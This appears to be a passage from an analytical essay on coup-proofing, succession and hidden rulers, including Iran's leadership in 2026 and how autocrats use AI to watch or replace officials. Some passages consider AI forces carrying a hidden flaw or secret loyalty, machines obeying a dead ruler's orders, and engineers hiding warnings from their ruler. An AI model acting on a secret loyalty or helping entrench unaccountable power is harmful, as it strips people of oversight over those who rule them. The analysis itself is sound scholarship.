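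A succession rule helps partly because everyone knows it. A hidden ruler, who cannot publicly name an heir, could still publish a rule that names nobody, for example that the machines will obey whoever a particular council elects. The council members would have a reason to want the ruler dead, though each would have only a chance of gaining from the death.

Under full automation, there would be no supporters who needed reassurance, so a ruler who did not care what happened after death could do without an heir. A ruler who wanted lock-in would still need one, unless machines kept carrying out the ruler's instructions after death. If doctors could add decades to the ruler's life, even a young heir would have a long wait, which would undo much of the advantage of choosing a son over a brother.

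### When assassins succeed

The effects of an assassination are hard to measure because assassins tend to strike in troubled countries. If a dictator is killed and the government collapses a year later, it might have collapsed anyway.

Countries where somebody tries to kill the leader differ from countries where nobody does. Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* therefore compares attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, using data on all national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Once an attempt is under way, small accidents often decide whether the leader lives, so the countries where the leader survived are a good guide to what would have happened in the other countries if the leader had lived.

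On average, countries moved towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated, and the change lasted. The published version of the study lists 298 assassination attempts, 59 of which killed the leader. It estimates that a transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt failed. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions. Successful assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

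This is better evidence than most in this field, but it includes only 59 deaths, and not all of those killed were autocrats. Whether an attempt succeeds may also depend less on chance than the method assumes. A well-guarded ruler is more likely to survive, and good guards may be more common in strong states that would have resisted democracy anyway.

The result means that a ruler's death can bring down the system along with the ruler. This probably happened because officials and soldiers had to decide whether to keep the old system going once the autocrat was dead, and some did not. If machines kept obeying a dead ruler's instructions, or switched at once to an heir, nobody would have that decision to make. The death would then change only who ruled, or perhaps nothing. In the maintainer stage, the engineers could still choose whether to keep the system going.

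A system that carried on without the ruler would also discourage attackers who hoped to free the country, though not those who only wanted revenge.

### Organisations that lose their leader

Governments have killed and captured the leaders of rebel and terrorist groups for decades, so researchers have far more cases of decapitation to study among these groups than among states. Researchers disagree about how well decapitation works.

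Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) used much the same method as Jones and Olken, comparing the successes and failures among 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns. When an attempt succeeded, governments were more likely to defeat the insurgents and violence was more likely to fall. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) followed 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008 and found that groups that lost their leader were more likely to end. The effect was smaller for older groups, and may have disappeared for the oldest.

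Price argues that terrorist groups find it hard to replace a leader partly because they are secret. They write little down, and much of the information about people, money and plans is only in the leader's head. A hidden ruler would be hard to replace for the same reason if nobody else knew how the parts of the government fit together, which Arendt thought was true of totalitarian leaders. Records and a trained deputy would solve this problem, but they would also give someone else the means to take over.

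Jenna Jordan is more sceptical about decapitation. In *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), she examined more than a thousand cases, involving groups such as Hamas, al-Qaeda and Peru's Shining Path. She found that groups tended to survive if they had a developed bureaucracy, strong popular support or an ideology that did not depend on one person. Her results are hard to compare with Johnston's because she did not rely on failed attempts as a baseline, and because governments may target the leaders of the toughest groups most often.

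Bureaucracy protects these groups more than being spread out does, because it gives them fixed roles, written procedures and people ready to step up. A network of scattered cells may lack all three. States usually have them, which helps explain how Iran could install a new supreme leader in 2026 after the old one was killed.

The organisation's survival also differs from the ruler's. A bureaucracy that can replace a dead leader in a week can probably replace a living one too. A ruler who cares mainly about staying alive might prefer a government that would collapse without them, since everyone who depended on it would then want to keep the ruler safe, as Arendt thought Hitler's and Stalin's men did. A ruler who cares more about lock-in has reason to prefer a government that would survive their death.

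### What carries over to a ruler without subordinates

Most of these findings should still apply in the assistance stage, because the people whose behaviour they describe are still there. After that stage, whether each finding still applies depends on why it holds.

In De Bruin's account of counterbalancing, for example, palace guards fight because they fear for their jobs, a motive robots would not have. A second robot force would defend the ruler only if it could recognise a coup and had instructions to oppose it. If both forces ran on copies of the same AI, one hidden flaw or secret loyalty could affect both at once, making two forces no safer than one. But machines would not resent a new rival, so a ruler could divide them without provoking a mutiny, though any remaining human engineers might resent the division.

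Cabinet posts and defence ministries matter because the people in them can command others. Under full automation, a ruler could appoint a defence minister who controlled nothing. The ruler could not then use the African data to judge whether the title was dangerous. The data might apply again if the minister held one of the keys that the machines accept.

The findings about death and succession depend less on subordinates. A ruler with perfect machines still ages, and a named heir still gains from the ruler's death. But nobles in the European data could rally behind a prince, while an heir in a fully automated state would need only the machines. This could make a coup by an heir easier, because the heir would have nobody to persuade, or impossible, if the machines would not obey the heir while the ruler lived.

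Selection bias affects nearly all of this evidence, because threatened rulers adopt more protection. Suppose endangered rulers face a 10% yearly risk of a coup, which a guard cuts to 6%, while safe rulers face a 2% risk and have no guard. If all the endangered rulers adopt guards, the coup rate will be three times as high among guarded rulers as among unguarded ones. This could suggest that guards cause coups, even though they prevent four in ten. Studying only rulers who survived would make guards look more effective than they are, because it would leave out the cases where guards failed.

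Researchers can adjust for risks they can measure, such as poverty or a history of coups, but not for what a ruler has heard about a particular general. The best remedy is to compare cases that differ almost by chance, such as failed and successful attempts on a ruler's life. Nobody has found an equally good test for counterbalancing or power-sharing.

The same difficulty will affect the first statistics on rulers who automate their armies. The rulers most eager to replace soldiers with machines may be those who trust their soldiers least, and the soldiers will expect to be replaced. If these rulers suffer more coups than others, it will be hard to tell whether automation provoked the coups or whether rulers already in danger were more likely to automate.

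## Rulers who hid, used doubles or ruled through others

Nobody has built a dataset of hidden rulers like those for coups and assassinations, so the evidence on whether hiding works comes from individual cases. Most are poorly documented, because a ruler who hides well leaves few records and the people who know how it was done usually have good reasons to keep quiet.

Most of the known cases are exposed deceptions or stories that somebody profited from telling. Rumours of doubles spread easily because both the ruler and his enemies can use them. They make attackers hesitate even if no double exists, and they let his enemies call him a coward.

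A handful of cases can show that something is possible, and sometimes how it happens, but not how often. Suppose historians found five rulers who governed through front men, and none of them lost power to a front man. The chance of losing power this way could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate about one in twenty groups of five rulers would all avoid it by luck.

### Doubles

The best-documented modern double is M. E. Clifton James, an actor serving in the British army's pay corps. In May 1944 the army sent him to Gibraltar and North Africa dressed as General Bernard Montgomery, to mislead the Germans about the coming invasion of France. James published a memoir, and British files confirm the operation. A double can therefore fool people, at least briefly and at a distance, but German commanders do not seem to have changed their plans because of James.

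Felix Dadaev's story has much weaker support. Dadaev, a dancer and juggler from Dagestan, said in his eighties that he had stood in for Stalin on public occasions, starting during the Second World War. The main evidence is his own word, given more than sixty years after the events. He was about forty years younger than Stalin, so he would have needed a lot of make-up and an audience that stayed well back. The story is unproven but possible, since Soviet security officers could certainly have found and silenced a lookalike, and photographs of the young Dadaev resemble Stalin.

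Saddam Hussein's doubles are probably a myth, or at least greatly exaggerated. In 2002 a German forensic scientist, Dieter Buhmann, compared photographs and film for a television programme and concluded that at least three other men had appeared as Saddam. But lighting, age and camera angle can make the same face look different, and Buhmann had no known double to check his results against. A year later the Americans held Saddam, many of his officials and much of his archive, and no double was confirmed. Saddam himself told his FBI interviewer, George Piro, that such things belonged in films. He might have lied out of vanity, but by then he had little left to protect. The most famous supposed double, Latif Yahia, claimed to have impersonated Saddam's son Uday, and journalists who investigated his account found reasons to doubt it.

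Even if all these stories were true, they would be weak evidence that doubles kept rulers safe, since nobody has shown that an attacker ever struck a double in place of Stalin or Saddam. Saddam hid successfully for about eight months after the 2003 invasion. American soldiers found him after an associate told interrogators where to look, and a double could not have protected him from that.

### The Organisation

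The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, hid almost all its leaders. Its officials gave orders in the name of *Angkar*, "the Organisation", and did not tell ordinary Cambodians who belonged to it, or even that it was a communist party. They warned villagers that Angkar had as many eyes as a pineapple.

The historian David Chandler describes this secrecy in *Brother Number One*, his biography of the movement's leader. A man called Pol Pot became prime minister in 1976, but the name was new. Foreign analysts were not sure at first that he was Saloth Sar, a former schoolteacher who had led the party since the early 1960s. He did not announce the party's existence until September 1977, more than two years after it took power. One of his brothers learned who ruled the country when he saw Pol Pot's portrait in 1978.

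Safety was clearly one motive. The party had spent the 1960s hiding from the Cambodian police, and its previous leader had disappeared in 1962. Pol Pot's deputy, Nuon Chea, told visiting Danish communists in 1978 that secrecy was basic to everything the party did. He considered losing two or three leaders worse than losing two or three hundred members.

But the secrecy worked best against villagers, who were unarmed, hungry and closely watched, and could hardly have hurt the leaders. Pol Pot feared his own commanders and officials far more, and they knew who he was. His security police sent thousands of party members to S-21 prison and tortured them into confessing to plots. Such confessions are worthless, so nobody can tell how many of the plots were real. In 1978 troops in the east of the country resisted a purge, and some of the survivors joined the Vietnamese invasion, which overthrew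 the regime without needing to find Pol Pot.

No proxy took over from Pol Pot. Angkar was only a name, and the public head of state, Khieu Samphan, had little power of his own. Pol Pot escaped the Vietnamese invasion and led a guerrilla army until 1997, when one of his commanders, Ta Mok, arrested him.

By 1978 the regime was giving up some of its anonymity. Prisoners at S-21 were painting and sculpting portraits of Pol Pot for public display. The leaders may have decided that Cambodians would fight harder against Vietnam for a man than for an anonymous organisation.

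### Retired emperors, shoguns and regents

In Japan, people ruled through others for centuries, for reasons that had little to do with safety. G. Cameron Hurst's *Insei* (1976) is a history of the emperors who abdicated but kept governing. Shirakawa, the first to do so for long, abdicated in the winter of 1086–87 and dominated the court until he died in 1129. His son, grandson and great-grandson reigned in turn, each taking the throne as a small child.

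The retired emperor Shirakawa wanted to control the succession and build up his family's wealth. The Fujiwara family had long governed as regents for emperors whose mothers were Fujiwara daughters, but a retired emperor could govern for a child emperor instead, as his father or grandfather. Shirakawa did not hide his power. Retired emperors had their own offices and staff, and petitioners knew to go to them.

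A child emperor used as a proxy became harder to control as he grew up, so retired emperors made him abdicate in favour of another child. Toba removed Sutoku from the throne this way in the 1140s, and Sutoku did not forgive it. When Toba died in 1156, Sutoku fought the reigning emperor, Go-Shirakawa, for control of the court. Both sides called in warriors, and Sutoku lost.

The warriors gained most from the quarrel. In 1179 one of their leaders, Taira no Kiyomori, put Go-Shirakawa under guard, and by 1192 another, Minamoto no Yoritomo, was governing much of the country as *shogun*, the emperor's military commander. After Yoritomo's death, the shoguns lost power too. His widow's family, the Hōjō, ruled as regents for shoguns whom they brought from the capital as children. When the shogun Yoritsune grew up and began to gather supporters, the regent replaced him in 1244 with his small son. Later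 the head of the Hōjō family often held the real power while a relative served as regent, so the man in charge might not be the emperor, the retired emperor, the shogun or the regent.

Figureheads occasionally fought back. Emperor Go-Daigo refused to be a figurehead and helped bring down the Hōjō in 1333, but he needed the help of a general who changed sides and soon turned on him too. In 1868 a coalition of domains overthrew the last shogunate in the emperor's name. The emperor was useful to the shoguns because people accepted his right to rule, and he was useful to their enemies for the same reason.

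### Iran loses its leader

The record on Iran's hidden ruler is much fuller, because journalists and analysts have followed him since the week he took office. Much of their information comes from anonymous officials, exiled opponents and governments at war with Iran, who often have reasons to make him look weaker or stronger than he is.

Iran's *supreme leader* is a cleric who commands the armed forces and makes the final decisions on war and peace. The Assembly of Experts appoints him, and voters elect its 88 clerics from a list of approved candidates. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, or the Guards, is a force separate from the regular army, founded after the 1979 revolution to protect the new system. It began as a form of counterbalancing and has since acquired large business interests and much political power.

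On 28 February 2026 an American and Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader for nearly 37 years, in his own compound in Tehran. Vatanka (2026), in *After Khamenei*, notes that Khamenei had publicly warned of foreign spies inside his security forces, yet gathered his defence council in the most obvious place. The campaign also killed the chief of the general staff, the commander of the Guards and the defence minister. Vatanka suggests that Khamenei may have been careless because he was ready to die a martyr, which would have given him little reason to hide.

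According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), he had selected three possible successors in case he did not survive the war. Within a day of his death, a council of three took over his duties, as the constitution requires. Its members were President Masoud Pezeshkian, Chief Justice Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Eje'i and Alireza Arafi, a senior cleric. On paper they commanded the armed forces together. They had not chosen one another. Vatanka doubted at the time whether the elderly Assembly of Experts could meet under bombardment to replace them.

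On 9 March, the state news agency announced that the assembly had elected Khamenei's son Mojtaba (Janes, *Appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Supreme Leader of Iran*, 2026). The assembly's members may not have had a free choice. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) names four powerful men who reportedly pressed them to pick Mojtaba, in some cases by threatening them and their families. The four men, Ahmad Vahidi, Mohammad Ali Jafari, Hossein Taeb and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had all held senior posts in the Guards.

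Mojtaba was wounded in the strike that killed his father, and he took office without appearing in public. He hid his location and state of health, but everybody knew his name and position.

### Who made the decisions

In March the Guards were already making a large share of the decisions. Vahidi had led them in practice since their commander died on the first day of the war, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026). The institute's analysts had thought since March that he and his circle had an outsized role in government. An air strike killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates security and foreign policy. Mohammad Baqer Zolqadr, a former Guards commander, replaced him.

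A fragile ceasefire in April, nearly six weeks into the war, brought quarrels into the open. Ghalibaf, now the speaker of parliament, was trying to keep his role in talks with the United States, and Vahidi's circle appeared to oppose him. Glenn (2026) reported in The Washington Times that the institute saw such public disputes as a sign that nobody at the top was settling them. On the same day, The Vibes' *Khamenei succession ushers in collective wartime rule as IRGC tightens grip* (2026) cited officials and analysts who thought a group of commanders had replaced a single clerical ruler.

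By mid-May, analysts had begun to treat Mojtaba as a leader in name only. Gulf News' *Inside Iran’s 40-year power shift* attributes this to his injuries, isolation and fears for his security, which together forced him to delegate. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, said there that Mojtaba was not supreme in the way his father had been.

The best evidence that his consent still mattered comes from June. On 14 June, Iranian and American negotiators agreed a draft memorandum as the basis for a wider settlement. DW's *Iran after Khamenei* (2026) reports a statement, attributed to Mojtaba by state media, in which he said he had held a different view in principle but had agreed to the talks after President Pezeshkian gave him assurances. Pezeshkian would hardly have needed to persuade him if his opinion did not count. The statement also let Mojtaba share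 the credit if the deal worked and avoid blame if it failed, something his father had also been good at.

Others thought he decided nothing. GIS Reports' *Inside Iran’s fragmented decision-making structure* took the extreme position that the Guards dictated his decisions, so it made no difference whether he was conscious or in a coma. Probably only a very small circle of people could know whether this was true.

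In July the government held a vast funeral for Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba stayed away. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran’s new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* quotes Norman Roule, a former CIA officer, who predicted before the funeral that many people would take such an absence as a sign of weakness, incapacity or even death. But Raz Zimmt, an Israeli specialist on Iran, told the newspaper he was sure that Mojtaba was making the strategic decisions and that the men below him formed a collective that answered to him. American and Middle Eastern officials largely agreed, but said that he had to work through intermediaries, which was cumbersome.

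Pezeshkian gave conflicting accounts of how easily he could reach the leader. In July he told a group of industrialists that he had more access than before, but in early August he called communication "very difficult". The National's *Supreme leader with no supreme power* repeats a story from an opposition outlet, Iran International. According to that story, guards took the president to a secret place, where he spent a few minutes in a dark car beside a man he could not see, and he later asked whether the voice had really been the supreme leader's. The National could not confirm it. Even if the story is false, it illustrates how hard it can be for a hidden ruler's officials to tell whether an order is genuine.

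On 8 August the semi-official Mehr news agency released a video of Mojtaba talking to several men. The clip is less than 15 seconds long and has no date or location, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*. Three weeks later, Keath and Rising (2026) still wrote in *6 months in, Iran's leaders are defying the U.S* that he had not appeared in video or audio since the strikes. The clip does not necessarily contradict them, because it may predate the war.

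The day after the video, the leader's office announced senior appointments. FDD's *In Iran, the New Lineup Is the Same Hardline Regime* (2026) counts seven posts, including the heads of the general staff, the Guards and the Basij, a volunteer force that suppresses protests. Vahidi became head of the Guards and Taeb head of the Basij. Both were among the men who had reportedly pushed for Mojtaba's election. Several appointments only confirmed people in jobs they were already doing.

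The change at the security council is more revealing. Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guards in the 1980s and was already Mojtaba's military adviser, replaced Zolqadr as its secretary. Xinhua's *Mohsen Rezaei appointed as secretary of Iran's top security body* (2026) reports that Zolqadr became a political adviser. A month earlier, analysts at the Jamestown Foundation had named Zolqadr as one of three men who effectively ran the government day to day. His removal suggests that Mojtaba could still reassign a powerful official. It could also mean that Zolqadr's rivals had gained control of the decisions issued in Mojtaba's name.

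Mojtaba stayed out of sight through the autumn, communicating in writing and through deputies, and Rezaei increasingly spoke for Iran on war and peace. On 30 November Rezaei, wearing his Guards uniform, told CNN Iran's terms for reopening the Strait of Hormuz. He also placed conservatives in charge of energy, food security and infrastructure, areas that had belonged to Pezeshkian's civilian government.

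In the first week of December, well-informed people still disagreed about who ruled. Azizi (2026) argued in *Tehran Games* on 5 December that Mojtaba was consolidating power and that Rezaei's rise was part of it. On the same day the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, told a conference in California that the Guards were "calling the shots" and could remove the leader if they disliked what he did. Stephen N R notes in *‘They are calling the shots’* that Ratcliffe gave no evidence. The United States was blockading Iran's ports at the time. A few days earlier, an influential society of clerics in Qom had recognised Mojtaba as a *marja*, one of the highest ranks in Shia Islam.

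### Why the state survived

Iran may have survived these events because its institutions did not depend on any one person. The constitution specified who would take over and who would choose the successor. Deputies replaced dead commanders, and the security council kept working through three secretaries in less than six months. The armed forces also adopted what The National calls a "mosaic defence", which gives local commanders more authority so they can keep fighting if headquarters is gone. This explanation fits the research on decapitation, in which groups with a developed bureaucracy tended to outlast their leaders.

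The state may have survived for other reasons. In January, a month before the war, Iran's security forces had crushed nationwide protests and killed thousands of people, so the opposition was probably too weak to take advantage of the strikes. The April ceasefire then gave the surviving leaders time to reorganise. Even with the same constitution, the state might have fallen if the strikes had come during the protests.

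The institutions that kept the state running also fared differently. The interim council was meant to be temporary and ended after nine days. The Assembly of Experts chose a leader, perhaps under threat. The Guards lost their commander and many other officers but gained influence.

### Whether hiding kept the successor alive

Ali Khamenei met his commanders in a known place and died on the first day of the war. His son Mojtaba hid and, as far as anyone can tell, was still alive nine months later. Before Ali's funeral, an Iranian diplomat told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Mojtaba was unlikely to attend, partly because the United States or Israel might try to kill him. That fear was reasonable, since they had just killed his father.

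But several visible officials survived too. Pezeshkian and Mohseni-Eje'i joined a rally in Tehran soon after the strikes, and Ghalibaf flew to Switzerland in June for talks. Middle East Forum's *If Mojtaba Khamenei Is Injured* argues that men who can appear in public in wartime are unlikely to be the ones making the hardest decisions. The argument is flawed because it can explain any outcome, since a visible official's death can be blamed on his failure to hide and his survival on his unimportance. Israel and the United States may have spared some officials because they needed somebody to negotiate with, and they struck much less often after April. Hiding probably made Mojtaba safer, but nobody can say by how much.

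It also made governing slower. A source close to the talks told The National that Iranian negotiators could not agree and had to go back to different bodies for approval. Mediators carried paper notes and flew to Tehran because the leadership feared that its enemies would intercept electronic messages. American officials struggled to work out whom to talk to.

### Why the Guards gained power

The second reading is that the ruler's absence let authority drift to the Guards. This could plausibly happen in several ways. His messengers can alter his messages. A leader who cannot give a speech cannot bypass his generals and appeal to the public. Foreign governments look for someone they can reach, and when an interviewer asked Ratcliffe whether Washington had anyone in Tehran to talk to, he said there were Guards generals.

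The Guards' influence was growing long before the war, however, which suggests that hiding did not start their rise. Reza Talebi, a political analyst, told DW that Ali Khamenei had spent decades moving power from senior clerics to the security services and his own office. Khamenei could still make the Guards obey him, which shows that a strong force does not automatically control its ruler. His death removed that control, and within days the Guards' allies were reportedly deciding who would succeed him. Mojtaba was therefore indebted to the Guards before anyone could have noticed a long absence.

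His weak standing therefore probably mattered more than his concealment. He had kept a low profile even in peacetime, and few Iranians had heard him speak. The recognition from Qom in December may help, but it came nine months after he took office. A well-known leader with his own following might have hidden for a few months and lost much less.

Injury is harder to judge because the hiding conceals it. If his wounds left him unable to work for long periods, he would have had to delegate just as much without hiding. Rudaw's *CIA chief says IRGC calls the shots in Iran* (2026) explains that the constitution lets the Assembly of Experts remove a leader who can no longer do the job. Keeping him out of sight prevents the assembly, and everyone else, from finding out whether he still can.

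War would have strengthened the commanders under almost any leader. They control the missiles and the Strait of Hormuz, and negotiators cannot promise much without them. A better test will come if the war ends and Mojtaba appears in public. If he then overrules the Guards on something they care about, war and concealment were probably holding him back. If nothing changes, his weakness more likely came mainly from depending on the men who put him in power.

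The evidence so far does not show that the Guards have taken over completely. Mojtaba approved the June memorandum against the position of Vahidi's faction, which opposed concessions. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* (2026) calls the approval a notable success for Pezeshkian, but judges that Vahidi's side continued to guide policy on the talks. The August appointments could reflect either the Guards' power or Mojtaba's, because the people he promoted were largely both Guards and his personal allies. Williams (2026), in *More confrontational Iran's new hardline security leadership*, credits him with shaping the choices but calls his influence uncertain.

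Even if Ratcliffe is right that the Guards could remove Mojtaba, they have good reasons to keep him. The constitution gives them no power to appoint or dismiss a leader, and officials of every faction still have to pledge allegiance to him. Orders in his name carry a religious authority that no general has. The Hōjō kept their shoguns for similar reasons, and replaced a shogun mainly when he became inconvenient. A leader in this position may be fairly safe from a coup as long as he asks for little.

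A ruler with decisive AI power could avoid part of Mojtaba's predicament by sending signed orders straight to machines. But machines cannot take orders from a note hand-carried by a mediator, so the ruler would have to stay in electronic contact with them. Iran's leaders avoid electronic contact because they think it could get them killed.

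## How governments now use AI to watch and replace officials

Mojtaba Khamenei has to govern through messengers and commanders whose work he cannot easily check. Most rulers have some version of this problem, and Gunitsky and Schneier argue in *The AI Autocrat* (2026) that they can use AI to address it in two ways. A ruler can use AI to watch subordinates more closely, which Gunitsky's academic work calls "agency alignment via monitoring", or to replace them so that nobody is left to betray the ruler, which it calls "agency alignment via substitution". Either would ease the trade-off between choosing loyal subordinates and choosing competent ones. Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that this will work, at least for now, because the ruler would then depend on digital praetorians, the engineers who keep the machines running.

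### Watching officials

Officials who dislike an order can often delay it, leak it or quietly ignore it. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, explains that this is possible because politicians cannot fully observe what officials want or do. AI lets politicians see more by merging records that used to sit in separate systems. Nagawa regards officials' resistance as a protection for democracy, though an autocrat would see it as disloyalty.

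The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies built the most ambitious version of such monitoring, a system its researchers called Zero Trust (Chen, 2019, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*). It compared records from more than 150 government databases and mapped each official's family and friends. If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bought a car or bid for a government contract, the system estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities when the estimate passed a set level. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built a road it was given money for.

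Gunitsky writes that Zero Trust flagged 8,700 officials and probably worked too well, so local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it watched. Chen reports that it had caught 8,721 people since 2012, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The system covered about 1% of China's counties and cities and accounted for about 0.6% of the more than 1.4 million officials and party members disciplined nationwide over roughly the same period. This comparison doesn't suggest that Zero Trust caught far more people than ordinary inspectors did, though it is rough because the trial areas were poor and may have had fewer officials than average.

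Local governments may therefore have had other reasons for dropping it. Some officials objected that no law allowed a computer to read sensitive databases, and one researcher thought local governments might be uncomfortable with the technology. Chen relied mostly on unnamed researchers, and none of the local authorities answered his questions.

It matters more to a ruler that Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county turned the system off themselves, so the governments being monitored could shut down the monitoring. The researchers had limited the trial to remote areas to avoid provoking resistance, especially from the most powerful bureaucrats. Those bureaucrats are the best placed to overthrow a leader, so the trial is weak evidence about whether AI could keep them in check.

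Zero Trust also required a lot of human work. Discipline officials spent many hours labelling suspicious records to train it. One told Chen that no officials wanted to hand over their data, though they usually did under "a bit of pressure". The system gave poor explanations for its conclusions, so people had to check them and make every final decision.

China has continued to monitor officials with AI, often in narrower areas. In Zhejiang province, software flagged several public tenders, and in January 2025 inspectors detained Feng Jiang, a state assets administrator who had taken bribes from bidders to pay off review committees. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* quotes a local inspector who said there were too many tenders to examine and the data gave his agency leads. OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026)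 records several verified cases there. Eight government agencies have since issued guidelines for using such tools in public bidding, and the party's top anti-graft body plans to use more AI and big data, according to Yang's *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (2026).

Bidding suits this kind of monitoring because bids and payments leave records, while a conversation between two generals on a walk does not. A cloud system in Guizhou province came closer to coup-proofing. By 2019, it tracked the movements of every police officer. A ruler with a similar system for soldiers could see a regiment leave its barracks at night but could not tell which side it was on.

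### Announcements and results

Governments have gone less far in replacing officials with AI than in watching them. Gunitsky's closest example of replacement is at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, whose head, Margarita Simonyan, has said that some of its news anchors are not real people. She was pleased that they need no salary and that the police won't search their homes. They also can't protest the way the television editor Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022, when she walked onto the set of a live Russian newscast with an anti-war sign.

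The evidence that these synthetic anchors are in use comes from a professional propagandist, though the technology exists. Their value against a coup is doubtful in any case. The Turkish plotters of 2016 had a newscaster read their statement, and a human newscaster can refuse or look frightened. A synthetic anchor reads whatever text it is given, so plotters who captured the studio could use it to broadcast their own statement.

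Other examples are statements about the future. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister told a forum in Moscow that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more." That was an opinion about what is possible, not a commitment to dismiss anyone. The Emirati plan to have AI agents run half of federal operations has a two-year deadline, which has not passed. Automating half of operations also would not necessarily replace half of officials. If software drafts every permit but a civil servant still has to approve each one, a government could call the work automated while still depending on that civil servant.

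The US government disclosed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration. But Nathan Sanders and Schneier point out that the list includes planned uses as well as active ones.

Autocracies' documented uses of AI mostly help officials rather than replace them. The head of Russia's Investigative Committee said in July that software now searches terabytes of video for his investigators and has identified hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that China's surveillance still depends on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but millions of people still took to the streets in January 2026,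 and the government survived because armed men, some from foreign militias, were willing to shoot.

A government's risk of a coup also depends on which jobs it automates first. Permit clerks can strike, but they seldom seize power. A government could automate half of its work and still face the same risk if that half didn't include the army.

### What the engineers can hide

A ruler will find it much harder to tell whether an engineer has set up a warning system honestly than whether a general has taken a city, which is usually clear. If a week passes without alerts, there may have been no plots, or the system may have missed them.

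The engineers choose what information reaches the ruler and in what form. They also decide which threats the system flags and can adjust the software that selects whom to arrest. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky suggests that a future ruler will get such news from software that sorts intercepted messages, camera feeds and regional reports. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could keep that news from the ruler during the few hours when it mattered.

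In this hypothetical example, the engineers can help a rebel with troops take power by withholding a warning, but they can't take power themselves unless the army also runs on their software, as it might in the maintainer stage.

A ruler could counterbalance the engineers by hiring a second team to check the first. But if the teams disagreed, the ruler would have to choose between two technical explanations without understanding either. The second team might also find it easier to join the first than to report it.

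Gunitsky's best evidence that governments already treat technical workers as hard to replace comes from Russia. When IT specialists fled after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government let tech workers defer conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When it mobilised reservists seven months later, it gave IT workers full waivers. An AI system may need only a few engineers, but Gunitsky argues that a government cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep them all.

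Russia also needed IT workers for its banks, factories and war effort, so these favours do not prove that Putin feared them. He also did not share power with them, since he could withdraw the waivers and subsidies at any time.

### Renting the machines

A ruler who distrusts local engineers can rent AI from abroad, and most autocracies have little choice but to do so. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that is the Emirates' flagship AI project. Even in China, the leading models come from private companies such as DeepSeek rather than from the party or state agencies.

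An American company is unlikely to want to rule Abu Dhabi, so in that respect it is safer to rely on than an ambitious local engineer. But it has to obey the US government. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Fable. Three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using it. Schneier explains that Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. The order covered the company's two most advanced models, and the government lifted it on 30 June.

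A foreign ministry that ran on those models would have lost them for 18 days, even if Washington had no quarrel with it. It could probably have switched to another supplier's model, though perhaps a worse one. An order that covered every American company would have been much harder to escape. A foreign government that can cut off the models a state relies on has the same kind of leverage as striking power-station workers.

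The ruler could instead keep a copy of a model on computers inside the country, where no foreign company could switch it off. But the ruler would then depend again on local engineers, who would have to maintain the computers and retrain the model.

### Five plotters among ten thousand

Even if the engineers are honest and the machines stay on, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the ruler could not rely on AI to find enemies in advance. Any system that estimates risk needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who then have a grievance, while a high one misses real opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

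The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are dangerous. It flags nearly all of the ten but also about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged people is dangerous.

A ruler looking for plotters among palace officials has fewer people to check than in the whole population. Suppose that five of 10,000 officials are plotting, and that a test is right 99% of the time for both plotters and loyal officials. It will probably flag all five plotters, along with about 100 loyal officials. About one in twenty flagged officials is then a plotter, which is far better than one in a thousand but still a poor reason to arrest anybody. The test could also create plotters: if just five of the 100 loyal officials learned that they were under suspicion and turned on the ruler to save themselves, as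 Macrinus did, the number of plotters would double.

The size of the trade-off depends on how often the test is wrong, which better AI could change a great deal. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic", but this is true only in the sense that some trade-off always remains.

| Accuracy of the test | Plotters flagged, out of 5 | Loyal officials flagged, out of 9,995 | Chance that a flagged official is a plotter |
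|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 5 | about 100 | 5% |
| 99.9% | about 5 | about 10 | 33% |
| 99.99% | about 5 | about 1 | 83% |

These figures are for a single round of testing. If each month's errors were independent, a ruler who ran the 99% test every month would flag more than 1,100 loyal officials over a year. The 99.99% test would flag about 12.

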